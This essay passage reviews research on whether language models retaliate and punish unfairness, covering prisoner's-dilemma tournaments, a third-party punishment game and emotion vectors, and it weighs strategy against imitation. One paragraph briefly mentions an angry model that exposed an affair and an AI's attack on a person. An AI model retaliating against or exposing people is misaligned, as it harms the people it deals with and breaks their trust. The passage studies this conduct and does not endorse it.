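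Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison, with seven tournaments in the style of Axelrod's. Most started with 24 players: two copies each of ten simple strategies, including tit-for-tat, and two each of a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every language model got the same instructions to maximise its score, along with the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after each round. After each phase, copies of higher-scoring players could replace lower-scoring ones. The table shows how often the more advanced models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, cooperated.

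| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When the game had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, another round was too unlikely for even permanent retaliation to deter defection, so defecting was the better way to earn points. Gemini defected, and its number of players grew from 2 to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever, and its players died out.

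Gemini also retaliated readily and exploited partners that cooperated too much. In a final tournament, both models played against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and two programs, one that tried to guess its opponent's strategy and one that moved at random. Claude was the most willing to cooperate again with a partner that had exploited it, but it finished with more copies than GPT-4o mini. All three models cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time.

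The models therefore differed considerably in how readily they retaliated, although they had the same instructions and had all learned from human text. Differences in how the companies trained them presumably explain this. This variation is evidence against the idea that every capable model must develop the same temperament, although newer models are much more capable and might differ less. The researchers also ran each tournament only once, so the winners may have been partly lucky.

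The models wrote a short explanation of each of their nearly 32,000 moves, often mentioning how long the match might last and what kind of opponent they seemed to be facing. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this was real reasoning, since random endings and unfamiliar opponents made it hard to rely on memorised answers. But the payoffs were the standard ones for the prisoner's dilemma, and a model could have learned from a textbook that players should defect when another round is unlikely.

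### Paying to punish unfairness

Giving up points to punish someone it will never meet again would be a better sign of vengeance in a model than retaliation in a repeated game. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outraged AI* with a game in which one player divides 30 points with another while a third, the observer, watches. The split ranges from even to 20 points for the first player and 10 for the second. The observer has 10 points and can spend a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the first player's points to zero. Each of the 60 rounds has new players, so the observer can't gain from a reputation.

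The researchers compared people with the models GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They used each model to simulate 1,017 observers, each based on the age, sex and personality scores of a real participant. Before and after each decision, the simulated observers rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt.

All four models punished more than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishing required them to give up more points. The models mostly accepted even divisions and punished anything else, including 16 points to 14. An observer who gives up 5 points to punish that division loses half of what it has because someone kept one point more than half. When punishing required more points, three of the models cut back less than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more.

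Ratings of unpleasant emotion also correlated more strongly with punishment in most of the models than in people. The correlation was 0.73 for o3-mini and 0.19 for people. Both people and models punished less often when the researchers stopped asking for ratings. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' emotional states guide their decisions, and that the experiment rules out the possibility that the models were merely repeating patterns from their training text.

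The experiment shows that asking a model about emotion increases punishment, but it doesn't show that an emotional state causes the increase. Once a model has written that an unfair division feels very unpleasant, that statement becomes part of the text it is continuing. In human writing, people who have just said they are outraged often go on to do something about it. A model could learn that sequence without having a separate emotional state. To find out whether it has one, the researchers would have to measure its internal activity, which they name as a direction for future work.

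The points were also worth nothing to the models. People could exchange theirs for money, though 10 points came to only a tenth of a yuan. Someone who spends pretend money to punish a pretend cheat hasn't shown that he would spend real money. Because the researchers had told each model to play a particular person, a model that acted indignant may also just have been following instructions.

### Imitation, function and strategy

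If these models were acting strategically, their retaliation should depend on what they stood to gain. Gemini's behaviour fits this best, since its cooperation collapsed when another round became unlikely. The punishment game fits it worst, because an observer trying to maximise its points would never have given any up to punish someone. The models were also no more reluctant to punish when it took more of their points. This counts against the explanation that they had learned a policy of punishing unfairness, which might benefit them in repeated dealings, and applied it out of habit.

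Imitation explains more of the evidence. It accounts for the angry model that exposed the affair, the influence of assigned characters and perhaps MJ Rathbun's attack and apology. It also explains some differences between the models and people, because people's writing isn't a fair sample of what they do. Stories about injustice tend to end with somebody punishing the offender, and few of them dwell on what the punisher loses by it. A model that learned from stories might therefore punish too readily and give too little weight to those losses. This is a guess, and training a model to condemn unfairness could have the same effect.

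Imitation can still produce a functional emotion. An actor so absorbed in a part that he really hit people would be dangerous wherever he had learned it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the emotion vectors came from pretraining, but they changed what the model did as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that post-training may have adapted them to guide the assistant's behaviour. According to Anthropic, post-training made some vectors, such as "gloomy" and "reflective", more active and others, such as "exasperated", less active.

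Researchers could test whether such a state is useful by removing it. Suppose a model plays a repeated game against partners that cheat whenever they can get away with it. If weakening its "angry" vector made it stop retaliating and lose points, the anger was helping it play. If it still retaliated just as effectively, the anger was unnecessary, at least in that game. The experimenters would need random directions for comparison, as in the Gemma experiment, because a change that leaves a model unable to write sensibly will also make it play badly.

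Researchers could separate strategy from imitation by changing how much a model gains from retaliating without changing how offensive the wrong would seem to a person, and then doing the reverse. For example, a polite partner might cheat the model of many points, and a rude one might insult it without affecting its score. A strategic model should punish the polite cheat and ignore the insults, while a model that imitates people would probably respond to both. The game should also have unfamiliar payoffs and a new story, so that the model can't reproduce an answer from textbooks. The tests already described for agents trained from scratch, such as giving the agent a chance to punish at a loss to itself in a known last round, would also help, though a language model might behave vengefully in them just because people do.

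That last difficulty affects any attempt to use language models as evidence about effective agents in general. If a model trained on millions of accounts of revenge turns out to be vengeful, we can't tell whether an agent without that training would be too. The cleanest comparison would train one model on text that includes anger and revenge and another on text that doesn't, then train both in a world where others could cheat them. If both developed a state like anger, the game-theoretic argument would gain a lot of support. If only the model trained on accounts of revenge did, the anger probably came from the human text.

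Removing all anger from the training text would be hard, because anger shapes court records, histories, complaints to shops and advice about difficult relatives, usually without the word appearing. It would also remove much of what a model needs to understand people, so the model might be calmer but less capable. Anthropic proposes a milder step, choosing pretraining text with more examples of people who stay composed under pressure. That might make models less likely to lash out, but it wouldn't show whether they would have developed anger without learning it from human text.
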